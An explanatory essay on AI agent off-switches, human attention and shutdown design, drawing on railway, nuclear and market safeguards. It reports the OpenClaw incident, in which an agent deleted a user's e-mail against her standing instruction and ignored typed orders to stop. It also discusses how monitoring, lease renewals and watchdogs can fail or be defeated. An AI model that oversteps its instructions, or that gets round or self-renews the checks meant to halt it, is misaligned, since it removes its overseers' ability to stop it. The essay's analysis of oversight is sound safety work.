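# Whether an AI agent's off-switch can be reached in time: shutdown mechanisms and human attention

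## What it takes to stop an AI agent in time

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or deleting files, with little or no human input between actions. An off-switch, or kill switch, is any way for people or machines to halt a running agent. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or a similar procedure, as Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery. But a person or another program must first detect the problem and then use the switch, and by then the damage may be complete.

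A small case from February 2026 shows how that happens. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw in her own time. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and has access to the user's files, online accounts and chat apps (Krebs on Security, 2026). Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it orders over WhatsApp. For weeks it had sorted a practice inbox without trouble. Then she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, which was far bigger, and to take no action until she told it to. By Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the conversation grew too long, and her instruction was lost when the software compressed it to make room. The agent began clearing the inbox.

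The agent posted its commands into the same chat, so Yue could watch the deletions happen. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what was going on, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The deletions continued. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote afterwards. She stopped the deletions by killing the processes on that machine, as Windows Central reported in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (2026). When she later questioned the agent, it replied that it had trashed or archived hundreds of e-mails, according to Landymore in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*.

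As a supervisor, Yue did nearly everything right. She was looking at the screen, quickly saw that something was wrong, and needed nobody's permission to stop the agent, but she had no switch within reach that worked when she used it. Much of the commentary treated the incident as an embarrassment for Meta, and Yue herself called it a rookie mistake. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that her post drew close to 10 million views and was discussed on the main stage of Mobile World Congress.

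Her original instruction had set up an approval arrangement, in which an action waits until a person allows it. Once the instruction disappeared, only supervision remained, in which the agent acts freely while a person watches and can interrupt. Nobody had chosen that arrangement, and it left the off-switch as the only safeguard.

The only evidence for the case is Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. But OpenClaw's published code can be checked, and it explains very well why three messages in a row had no effect.

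### Model, harness and five ways to stop

An agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot delete an e-mail or take any other action by itself. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the model, holds its accounts and tools, and turns its output into actions. The harness gives the model the conversation so far, runs any command in the model's output, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model's output contains no command or something interrupts the loop.

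A message from a phone therefore arrives at the harness first, and what happens next depends on what the harness does with it. In OpenClaw the harness is built around a program its developers call the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, the Gateway itself handles messages that consist of a command starting with a slash. Ordinary text goes to the model. Users can change how the harness treats a message that arrives in the middle of a run, but the default setting in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* is to "steer" the run at the next model boundary. In other words, the words join the conversation, the model processes them along with everything else, and the agent may or may not change course. (That page is a recent one, and the February version may have differed in detail.)

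A plea of this sort is a request. Whether it works depends on the same model whose output is causing the trouble.

OpenClaw did have a stop command in the chat. Before the incident, the harness would abort a run if the user sent "/stop" or a message consisting only of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". The record of the change that replaced this list, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, still shows it. The harness ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces but otherwise required an exact match. None of Yue's messages, including "STOP OPENCLAW", matched, and even "stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark. Several people told her afterwards that "stop" alone would have worked. The code suggests that they were right, though nobody seems to have tested it on a set-up like hers.

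The developers responded by adding fourteen phrases, two of which match Yue's messages, and by making the harness ignore trailing punctuation. A test in that change lists "do not do that" among the phrases that should not halt the agent, presumably because people also say it when giving ordinary instructions, and halting each time would produce false stops (halts of an agent that was doing nothing wrong). The developers had added the phrase by the release of version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). "Wait" has since disappeared from the documented list. A list of emergency words needs this kind of adjustment, and a user whose mail is being deleted is unlikely to remember which words currently work.

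A command that the harness carries out is still far better than a request to the model. Sending "/stop" in the chat aborts the session's work and clears its queue, and stopping a parent run also cancels the helper agents started from it, according to OpenClaw's documentation on sub-agents. But "/stop" does not always stop everything. In June 2026 the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for a fault in which "/stop" did nothing while a long command to compress the conversation was running, because the harness had never registered that command as something it could abort. Programs the agent has started in the background also need a separate kill, and the documented way to do that from the chat is to ask the agent.

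A visible stop button may not stop the agent either. Slack, the workplace chat service, lets users click to stop an agent, but Slack's *agent_session_stopped* explains that the click sends a notification to the agent's developer, whose own software has to halt the work. If the developer never wrote code to do that, the agent keeps running after the click.

Yue eventually ended the process. The operating system then shuts down the harness, regardless of how a message is worded or what state the model is in. All Things How, a site of technical instructions, warns OpenClaw users not to confuse "/stop", which ends the agent's current session, with a separate command typed on the computer, which stops the Gateway itself. Ending the process requires someone to be at the machine or have a working remote connection to it, and Yue was in another part of the building with a phone.

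Two further stops work from outside the computer. Revoking the agent's credentials (the passwords or access tokens that let it into an account) leaves the program running but makes the mail service reject its requests. The account's owner can usually do this from any device, but only one service at a time, and the agent keeps its other access. Cutting the network blocks every outside service at once. If the model runs on a provider's servers, as large models usually do, this also separates the harness from the model, so no new commands arrive. A command already running on the local machine may still finish, and an operator connected remotely may lose the connection too.

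### The chain of a stop

So "does it have an off-switch?" is a poor question to ask about an agent. In legal terms, Perez distinguishes the switch, which is an artifact, from the practice of stopping, which involves authority, evidence and people who know what to do. His simplest example is an escalator accident at a Massachusetts subway station on 27 February 2026. A man fell at the foot of the escalator and was caught in the steps, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. There was a marked, working stop button beside them that anyone could press without permission, but no one pressed it until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

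A stop that depends on a person takes five steps: an alarm or a visible sign on a screen reveals the trouble, a person notices it, the person decides that the agent should halt, the person reaches the switch, and the agent halts. The last step may itself take a while. On the escalator, the process failed somewhere between noticing the trouble and reaching for the button. In Yue's case, she had decided by 6:01 at the latest, but the process then stalled at reaching the switch for several messages. A trigger, the signal or rule that sets off a stop, can also act on a machine directly and skip the human steps, but the stop then depends entirely on the trigger.

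Each step takes time, and two lengths of time settle the outcome. *Time to stop* runs from the first harmful action until the agent can do nothing more. *Time to harm* runs from the same moment until the damage is serious or nobody can undo it. For a stop by a person,

time to stop = detecting + noticing + deciding + reaching the switch + halting,

and the stop succeeds if

time to stop < time to harm.

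The timing of Yue's case is only partly known. The screenshot shows hours and minutes but not seconds, so the time from her first question to her last message can only be narrowed to between two and four minutes. The full time also includes her run to the computer and however long the agent had been deleting messages before she asked. The time to harm is even less certain. The agent reported trashing and archiving messages, and many mail services let the owner recover trashed messages for a while. The harm was limited to her distress that evening if she could restore everything. If the same commands had erased messages permanently, the first few would have been lost within moments and hundreds within minutes.

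Time to harm therefore depends on what the agent can access, how fast it works, whether there is a backup, and how much loss the owner can tolerate. It can be close to zero. Landymore also mentions an OpenAI researcher who claims to have lost $450,000 when his OpenClaw agent gave the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet to a stranger. If the tokens leave in a single irreversible transfer, no one has time to stop it, however good the off-switch is.

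Failing to stop an AI system at all may be a more common problem than stopping it late. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. In the incidents where an agentic system was not stopped although a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly the technical means. These results are uncertain because reported incidents are a skewed sample, since problems that someone stops early seldom make the news, and because models did the classifying. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an agent has a working off-switch.

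### Two invented examples

The numbers in both examples are made up to illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence of how real agents or operators perform.

Suppose an agent starts deleting records it should keep, at 3 a second. Monitoring software raises an alert, and a person eventually shuts the agent down.

| Step | Delay | Time elapsed | Items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software raises an alert | 20 s | 20 s | 60 |
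| A person notices the alert | 40 s | 60 s | 180 |
| The person decides to stop the agent | 15 s | 75 s | 225 |
| The person reaches the switch | 30 s | 105 s | 315 |
| The agent halts | 5 s | 110 s | 330 |

The time to stop is 110 seconds, during which the agent deletes 330 items. Whether that is soon enough depends on the time to harm. If the owner can bear to lose 500 items, the time to harm is about 167 seconds, and the stop comes early enough. If losing 100 items is already too much, the time to harm is about 33 seconds, when the alert has gone off but nobody has seen it.

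Making the switch instantaneous would save 5 seconds and 15 items, while noticing the alert at once would save 40 seconds and 120 items. If the agent worked ten times as fast and people did not, it would get through 3,300 items in the same 110 seconds. People do not speed up along with the software they supervise, so faster agents tend to get through more items before someone stops them.

Delays are one half of the matter. The other is that a step may fail altogether. Suppose that when something goes wrong, the software raises an alert with probability 0.9. Given an alert, someone notices it in time with probability 0.7. Given that, the person orders a stop with probability 0.8, and given the order, the switch works with probability 0.99. The chance that all four happen is

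0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50.

Although the switch works 99 times out of 100, the agent is stopped in time in only about half of cases. A perfect switch would raise that figure from 49.9 to 50.4 percent, while raising the chance that someone notices from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring it to about 64 percent. But the switch is the easiest part to test, because a tester can press it and see whether the agent halts. A company that reports a successful test of its kill switch has measured whether the switch works, not how often the agent would be stopped in time.

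Each probability in the multiplication takes the earlier steps as given, so the steps do not have to be independent. A rate of noticing alerts measured on a quiet afternoon with one agent should not be used for a night when forty agents misbehave at once and one tired operator has to deal with all of them.

Both examples are simplified. The table treats every delay as fixed, when in practice the operator may take four seconds to notice or may be at lunch. The probabilities reflect only whether something happens in time, not how long it takes. A fuller treatment would combine the two and estimate how likely the time to stop is to be shorter than the time to harm. An average delay can look short enough even when many individual delays were far too long.

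### Four views and five questions

People who work on AI agents disagree about how to make sure an agent can be stopped in time. Some rely on a person who watches the agent and has a stop button. Others want stops that work without anyone noticing a problem, such as automatic halts or leases, which are permissions that expire unless someone renews them. Others would limit what an agent can do before it is stopped, or build agents that accept being switched off, which researchers call corrigibility. How well each approach works depends on five questions: whether a person can act before the harm happens, whether people can keep watching (which psychologists study as vigilance), whether the person who gets the alert orders the stop, whether automatic triggers fire when they should, and whether the stop reaches everything the agent has set in motion and leaves it all in a safe state.

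## The case for a person watching with a stop button

Yue recognized the trouble from a few lines of text on her phone because she remembered telling the agent to wait, an instruction the harness had lost. The case for having a person watch an agent depends on this kind of knowledge. A person knows what the task is for, what colleagues agreed last week and which mistakes would matter, and much of that never reaches the agent or its monitoring software.

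The same knowledge lets a person leave an odd but proper action alone. Suppose an agent deletes four thousand customer records in an afternoon because those customers all asked the company to erase their data. A rule that halts the agent after a hundred deletions would stop it wrongly, but the manager who handled the requests would let it finish. Now suppose the agent sends one e-mail with one attachment. A rule like that would not stop it, but the manager might see at once that the recipient works for a competitor. The manager can recognize either case when it happens, even if nobody thought of it when writing the rules.

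Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to score nearly a million agent actions for risk. Some of the riskiest looked like attempts to extract confidential data. The researchers believe that many of these were security tests but could not confirm it from the records, although a customer who had ordered such a test would have known.

Supporters of human oversight also want someone to be accountable for the outcome. An operator can explain afterwards why she let an agent run, and her employer or a court can judge the explanation. Perez draws here on the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list accountability as one of the roles a human can play in an automated process. They also warn that this person may become a "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's term for someone who takes the blame without having had control. If Yue had been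 an employee looking after a client's mail, she might well have taken the blame for an agent that kept going through three orders to stop. Accountability is a good reason to put a person in charge only if that person has a working switch and enough time to use it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes this view law for high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider (the company that puts a system on the market) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The legal scholar Melanie Fink, whom Perez cites, concludes that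 the article treats the overseer as a "fail safe".

The provider must enable overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

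The last item, Article 14(4)(e), requires that the system halt in a safe state, which takes more than a button that cuts the power. A halted system is in a safe state if it causes no further harm, including harm from unfinished work. For example, an agent stopped while moving records between two databases may leave some of them in neither. The Act does not define "safe state", as Perez points out, so the provider has to work out what it means for each system.

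The item on automation bias is weaker than it may look. Knowing about a bias does not remove it, and a trained overseer may still approve a recommendation without checking it after seeing dozens of plausible ones. The provision is also written mainly for systems that make recommendations and leave the final decision to a person. An agent that acts by itself gives its overseer a record of what it has already done, and relying too much on the agent means not checking that record.

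The European Commission's *Article 26* also places duties on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

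These rules are most definite about the last step in stopping a system, the machine's ability to halt. The machine must also give the overseer the means to monitor it. But the overseer must still notice the problem, decide to act and reach for the button, and someone with everything on the list could be asleep. Recital 73, one of the Act's explanatory notes, says that high-risk systems should include mechanisms to help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Neither article, however, sets a reaction time or limits how many systems one person may watch, and Perez finds that the Act also doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

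Defenders of the Act can point to its requirements that oversight be effective and that the measures be commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could read those words as ruling out one tired operator overseeing forty fast agents. Regulators already discount nominal human involvement elsewhere under the Act. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk, a hiring tool does not necessarily escape the class because a person formally makes the final decision. The classification depends on how much the tool actually influences the decision.

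Companies may not be reading the duties so strictly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organizational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume it is enough. But a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to oversight would notice a problem.

The EU postponed these high-risk duties in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and none of them applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Annex III includes recruitment, credit, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and the products include medical devices, toys and lifts. An agent that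 tidies its owner's private mail is on neither list, so Article 14 would not have helped Yue. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A system that conforms to the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards are the nearest thing to a test of whether oversight is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) found that standards for testing oversight were still under development in April 2025. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with later updates, records that by October 2026 they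 had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

### Approval, supervision and alerts

"A human in the loop" can mean several different jobs, two of which appear in Article 14. One is supervision, in which a person watches the system and can press a stop button. The other is approval, which applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. In a third arrangement, the person does other work until an alert comes in.

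| Arrangement | What the agent does | If the person is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Waits before each action that needs permission | The action does not happen, and work stalls |
| Supervision | Acts while a person watches | The agent continues, and nobody interrupts it |
| Alert | Acts until a trigger calls a person | The alert goes unanswered, and the agent continues unless its designers made silence halt it |

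Requiring approval is the safest option when nobody is there, because the agent is supposed to wait until someone answers. Nobody has to stop the agent before it does harm, since the action hasn't happened yet. But approval causes delays, and a person who must answer hundreds of requests may stop reading them. Approval also protects only the actions it covers, and only while the harness enforces it; Yue's requirement was one sentence in a conversation and lasted only as long as that sentence did.

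Supervision lets the agent work at its own speed, but someone has to watch for as long as it runs. If the supervisor goes to make coffee, the safeguard is gone, though nothing on the screen changes. Alerts require much less attention, so one person can be responsible for many agents, but that person learns only of problems that somebody wrote a trigger for. An odd action that no rule anticipated may never reach the person who would have understood it, which loses much of the advantage of having a person involved.

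An owner could require approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, and supervise the rest, provided that the harness can identify the irreversible ones in advance. Only 0.8 percent of actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible.

### What users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's study, published on 18 February 2026, shows which arrangements people choose. It uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, which the researchers could not link into whole sessions. The second comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, whose sessions they could follow from start to finish. They measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45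 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use automatic approval for everything about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions.

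More interruptions alongside fewer approvals may seem contradictory, but they can be two sides of competent supervision. A beginner who checks every command before it runs can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to break in. Someone who lets the agent run has given up that opportunity and has to catch mistakes as they happen. Experience should help, because a programmer who has watched hundreds of sessions knows which commands are routine and which deserve a closer look. Anthropic reads the figures in this way, as a sign that experienced users have changed their method of oversight and are still monitoring. It argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. (Anthropic sells the product and would benefit from such a rule, though Article 14 takes a similar line for most systems.)

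The agent sometimes stops itself. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stops to ask the user a question more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. This helps supervisors because they don't have to notice a problem first, and the agent waits for their answer. But most of the common reasons for stopping concern how to do the job. In 35 percent of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it sought approval or confirmation before acting. The researchers add that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that has lost an instruction, as Yue's had, may not detect any problem to ask about.

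The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, as the study acknowledges. They may also differ from other users in how they work. The curves cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have interrupted often from the start. Both curves also group users by experience, so they do not establish that people interrupt the sessions that run without approval. Some users may interrupt often only in sessions where they still approve actions.

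An interruption doesn't always prevent a mistake. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17 percent Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some people stopped Claude because they already had what they needed. These figures also rely on Claude's own classification of the reasons, and nearly all of the Claude Code work was programming, where a user can run the result and see whether it works. A supervisor in medicine or finance may find mistakes much harder to spot.

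The larger difficulty is that usage data record the interruptions that happened and leave out those that should have happened. Take 1,000 turns by experienced users, of which 90 end in an interruption, and suppose generously that every one was necessary. If 100 turns needed interrupting, the users caught 90 percent of the problems and missed 10. If 180 did, they caught half and missed 90. Both groups would appear in the data with the same rate of 9 percent. (Only that rate comes from the study.)

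A falling rate would be equally hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, or the staff may have been watching less closely, or both. To find out, someone would have to review the uninterrupted turns and judge which went wrong. Anthropic says privacy constraints prevent its researchers from inspecting users' sessions by hand.

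## The case for stops that need no one to notice

A supervised agent keeps running when its supervisor does nothing, whether all is well or she has left the room. Supporters of a default to stop, which engineers also call a fail-closed design, want the agent to run only while someone or something keeps confirming that it may, so that silence, failure or absence halts it. They also favour triggers that halt an agent without calling anyone first.

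Either method removes the human steps from a stop. In the invented example of the agent that deletes 3 records a second, noticing the alert, deciding and reaching the switch took 85 of the 110 seconds. If the alert had halted the agent, the deletions would have ended after 25 seconds and 75 records instead of 330. In the other invented example, the chance of a timely stop would rise from about 50 percent to 89 percent (0.9 × 0.99). However, nobody would be there to recognize a false alarm. If half of all alerts are wrong, they are a nuisance to an operator, but a switch connected to them will interrupt proper work half the times it operates.

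### The dead man's handle and the vigilance device

Railways met this problem when electric trains left the driver alone in the cab, without the fireman who had worked beside him on a steam engine. Engineers gave him a dead man's handle, a spring-loaded handle or pedal that he must hold down while the train moves. If he lets go, the spring pushes it back, the power cuts out and the brakes come on, so the train stops even if nobody sees him collapse.

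But the handle responds to pressure, which an unconscious body can supply. On 31 January 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, New South Wales, had a heart attack and passed out. The weight of his legs probably held the train's dead man's pedal in place. The train derailed on a curve at high speed. Seven people died, including the driver, and forty were injured. Some healthy drivers have also rested heavy objects on the pedal to save their feet.

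The vigilance device, which came later, requires repeated movement, so neither a slumped body nor a toolbox left on the pedal can keep the train running. In the version common on German railways, the driver holds down a pedal or button and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If he doesn't, he gets a warning, and then the train makes an emergency stop.

An inattentive driver can still release the pedal on time, though. One release every 30 seconds comes to 120 an hour, or nearly a thousand in eight hours of driving. Almost every time, nothing is wrong. The correct response is always the same, and the driver needs no information about the track ahead to make it. A late response can bring the train to an embarrassing halt. People quickly turn actions like this into habits, so a driver can soon work the pedal while thinking about something else.

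Britain's Automatic Warning System has a more serious form of the same weakness. A horn sounds in the cab as the train approaches a signal showing caution, and the train brakes automatically unless the driver presses a button to acknowledge it. A driver who passes one caution after another on a busy line may press the button by reflex, without taking in the signal, and so cancel the braking that would have protected him.

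These devices deal with a driver who collapses, which was their original purpose, but they don't establish that a conscious driver knows what is happening. Some newer ones count any movement of the throttle or brake as evidence that the driver is awake and restart their countdown, so he has fewer prompts to answer.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

A train can stop automatically when its driver fails to act, because a stationary train is usually safe. A nuclear reactor is harder to make safe this way because its fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction ends, and something must keep cooling it. Nuclear regulators therefore want a plant that shuts down and stays safe for a while without help from its operators. Perez finds a similar difficulty in process plants, where halting abruptly may let dangerous material escape.

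Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that protective systems should start automatically if a fault could become dangerous within about half an hour. Once they have started, "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes". A designer might meet this by providing a tank with enough cooling water that nobody has to start another pump early on.

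During the first half-hour, operators in the control room can still start a safety system before the automatic controls do, or step in if one fails. But by design, they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the signal that started it persists.

The 30-minute rule is based on the reasoning that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, facing a mass of alarms, and don't yet understand the situation. The rule keeps designers from building a plant whose safety depends on a decision made in those minutes. ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure isn't based on a systematic analysis of operators' response times.

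Regulators disagree about when the 30 minutes begin. ONR counts from when the plant indicates to the operators that a safety system is needed, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event that caused the trouble. Suppose the instruments took 5 minutes to reveal a fault. British operators would then have 30 minutes to respond, but only 25 under the association's rule. The association's rule also covers only reactors, whereas the British principle applies to nuclear facilities generally, although the owner of a simpler plant may argue that it adds little there. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site, as examples that designers must justify for their own reactor.

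The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified the question of a time rule for operators in 1978 and closed it in 2000 with no new requirement, according to its *Item B-17*. The commission's staff concluded that better training, simulators, new emergency procedures and plant-by-plant examinations had met the concern. American engineers still have to show that operators have enough time. The industry's current standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives methods for calculating and validating the time each action requires. According to GlobalSpec, an earlier edition set minimum intervals that a plant's design had to allow before relying on an operator.

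In a 1982 estimate of what a rule would be worth, the American staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands. They assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. These were rough assumptions in a calculation whose uncertainties the NRC called very large, but they are consistent with the British reasoning, since even in the later period operators were expected to fail ten times as often as the machinery.

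ONR allows exceptions, such as for a crane driver. A safety case may count on him to act in less than half an hour because he is already at the controls, he can see plainly when something is wrong, and the response is always to stop the crane. Someone watching a single agent with a working stop button may be in much the same position. But an operator called by an alarm to one of forty agents first has to find out what it was doing, so her position is closer to the reactor operator's.

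The rule is also limited to faults that designers are required to plan for, and the British version doesn't apply to severe accidents beyond those. This limit matters for agents because nobody has a comparable list of the ways they can go wrong. A dead man's handle doesn't need such a list, because it reacts to the driver's absence whatever the cause.

### Leases

A lease, a permission that expires unless renewed, applies the idea of the handle to software. It works in four steps.

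1. *Issue.* A service outside the agent's control grants the permission, with a list of what it covers and an expiry time. For example, the agent may use a mail account until 12:01:00.
2. *Check.* Before each action, a gate compares the expiry time with its own clock, and refuses the action if the time has passed. The gate can be part of the harness, or part of the mail service itself.
3. *Renewal.* Before the lease runs out, a person or a monitoring program asks the issuing service to extend it.
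4. *Expiry.* If no renewal arrives, the next check fails. Nobody has to send a stop order, so a broken connection can't prevent one from arriving.

The check does not use the model's text, so the compression that lost Yue's instruction could not have changed an expiry time stored in a gate. The agent must also be unable to renew its own lease, since a lease it could renew would not reliably stop it.

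How long an agent can go on after the last renewal depends on the length of the lease, the error in the gate's clock, and the length of the agent's longest single action. In an invented example, the lease lasts 60 seconds, the clock may be wrong by up to 2 seconds, and the longest action takes 20 seconds. In the worst case, the agent starts doing harm just after a renewal, and nobody is watching.

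| Time since the last renewal | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The service renews the lease, and the harmful actions begin |
| 60 s | The lease expires by the issuing service's clock |
| just before 62 s | The gate, whose clock is 2 seconds slow, allows one last action |
| 82 s | That action ends, and the agent can do nothing more |

In general,

longest time to stop = length of the lease + clock error + longest action,

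or 60 + 2 + 20 = 82 seconds here. An agent deleting 3 records a second would get through 246. An owner who can bear to lose 500 is safe without anyone having noticed a thing. An owner who can only lose 100 needs the agent to stop within about 33 seconds, and after subtracting the clock error and the longest action, that leaves a lease of 11 seconds. It would need more than 300 renewals an hour. Cutting the longest action from 20 seconds to 5 would allow a lease of 26 seconds instead, so splitting a large job into small pieces can be worth more than renewing more often.

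The calculation assumes that every action runs to completion once started. If the harness can kill an action partway through, the 20 seconds would be shorter, but the half-finished work may cause problems.

Short leases also produce more false stops. Forty agents with 60-second leases need 57,600 renewals a day. If one in 10,000 fails because of a network fault, about six agents a day halt needlessly. Trying a second time before the lease expires would reduce this to one false stop in nearly five years if the failures were independent, but they often aren't. A five-minute network failure would make both attempts fail for all forty agents. People who keep having to restart agents will be tempted to lengthen the lease or remove it.

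### Renewal by a person or by a monitor

The 82 seconds apply only if the renewals end, so the lease sets no limit on an agent that does harm while they continue. How well the lease protects against harm therefore depends largely on who or what renews it, and on what a renewal is evidence of.

If a person has to renew the agent's lease, the agent stops within a known time when she is absent, which fixes the main flaw in ordinary supervision. Her knowledge of the task still helps if she looks at the agent's work before renewing.

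But a renewal button requires sustained attention. A person in charge of forty agents with 60-second leases would have to press it every 1.5 seconds on average, which leaves no time to read anything and trains her to press without looking. Hour-long leases give her 90 seconds per agent, but an agent may then run for 3,622 seconds after its last renewal and delete nearly 11,000 records. To renew a lease, she could be required to answer a question that she can answer only by looking, such as which customer's files the agent is working on. That would make reflexive answers harder, but each renewal would take her longer.

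A monitor is a program that checks what the agent has done and renews the lease if it finds nothing wrong. It can do this every few seconds, all night, for any number of agents. If it crashes, the agents halt because their leases are no longer renewed, whereas a monitor that only raises alarms would go silent, just as it does when nothing is wrong.

Engineers have long used a simpler form of this, the watchdog timer, which counts down and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the timer, so it runs out when the software freezes. Watchdog timers are common in equipment that people can't easily reach, such as spacecraft. They are also easy to build badly. If one small routine resets the timer on a schedule while the rest of the program is stuck, the watchdog never restarts the computer. As with the driver's reflex, the signal keeps coming even when what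 it is supposed to confirm is no longer true.

A harness that automatically renews its agent's lease would repeat this mistake, because the renewal would show only that the harness was running, even if the agent was deleting the wrong files. A monitor would have to examine the agent's actions before renewing the lease, and if it failed to recognize the harm, it would keep renewing the lease indefinitely.

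An owner can require both a monitor and a person to keep renewing the agent's permission to run. The monitor might renew a 60-second lease while the person renews an hourly one, and the agent halts if either lease expires. A crashed monitor then stops the agent within 82 seconds, and a person who looks once an hour may catch some of what the monitor has missed. The lopsided nuclear rule can apply here too, so that the person could halt the agent at any time but couldn't renew its lease while the monitor was reporting a problem. That would protect against a hurried override, but she also couldn't save a legitimate job that the monitor had wrongly flagged unless someone else had the authority to release it.

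### A five-second pause in the futures market

A lease stops an agent when an expected confirmation fails to arrive, whereas an automatic trigger stops it in response to an event. Financial exchanges have used such triggers on fast programs for years. The best-known case is from 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash.

The CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares, gave their official account of the 2010 flash crash in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the regulators traced the crash to an investor who set out to sell 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The investor left the sale to a program that offered contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A rule tied to volume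 is dangerous in a panic because frantic trading raises the volume, which makes the program sell faster.

The Chicago exchange where the E-Mini trades, part of CME Group, had an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic, which pauses trading when a chain of waiting orders could push the price outside a set range. At 2:45:28 p.m. it paused the E-Mini for five seconds, without any official having to recognize a crash and order a halt. According to a passage quoted by Drum (2010), selling pressure partly eased and buyers' interest grew during the pause, and prices stabilized when trading resumed at 2:45:33.

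CME Group (2010) claimed that the five-second pause caused the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange had an interest in praising its own equipment. Staff slides from that May were more cautious, noting that the rebound began with the pause (CFTC and SEC, 2010). The timing suggests a link, and the pause could plausibly have helped by giving buyers a chance to return. But the evidence comes from one afternoon, and low prices attract buyers anyway, so nobody can say how far the market would have fallen without the pause.

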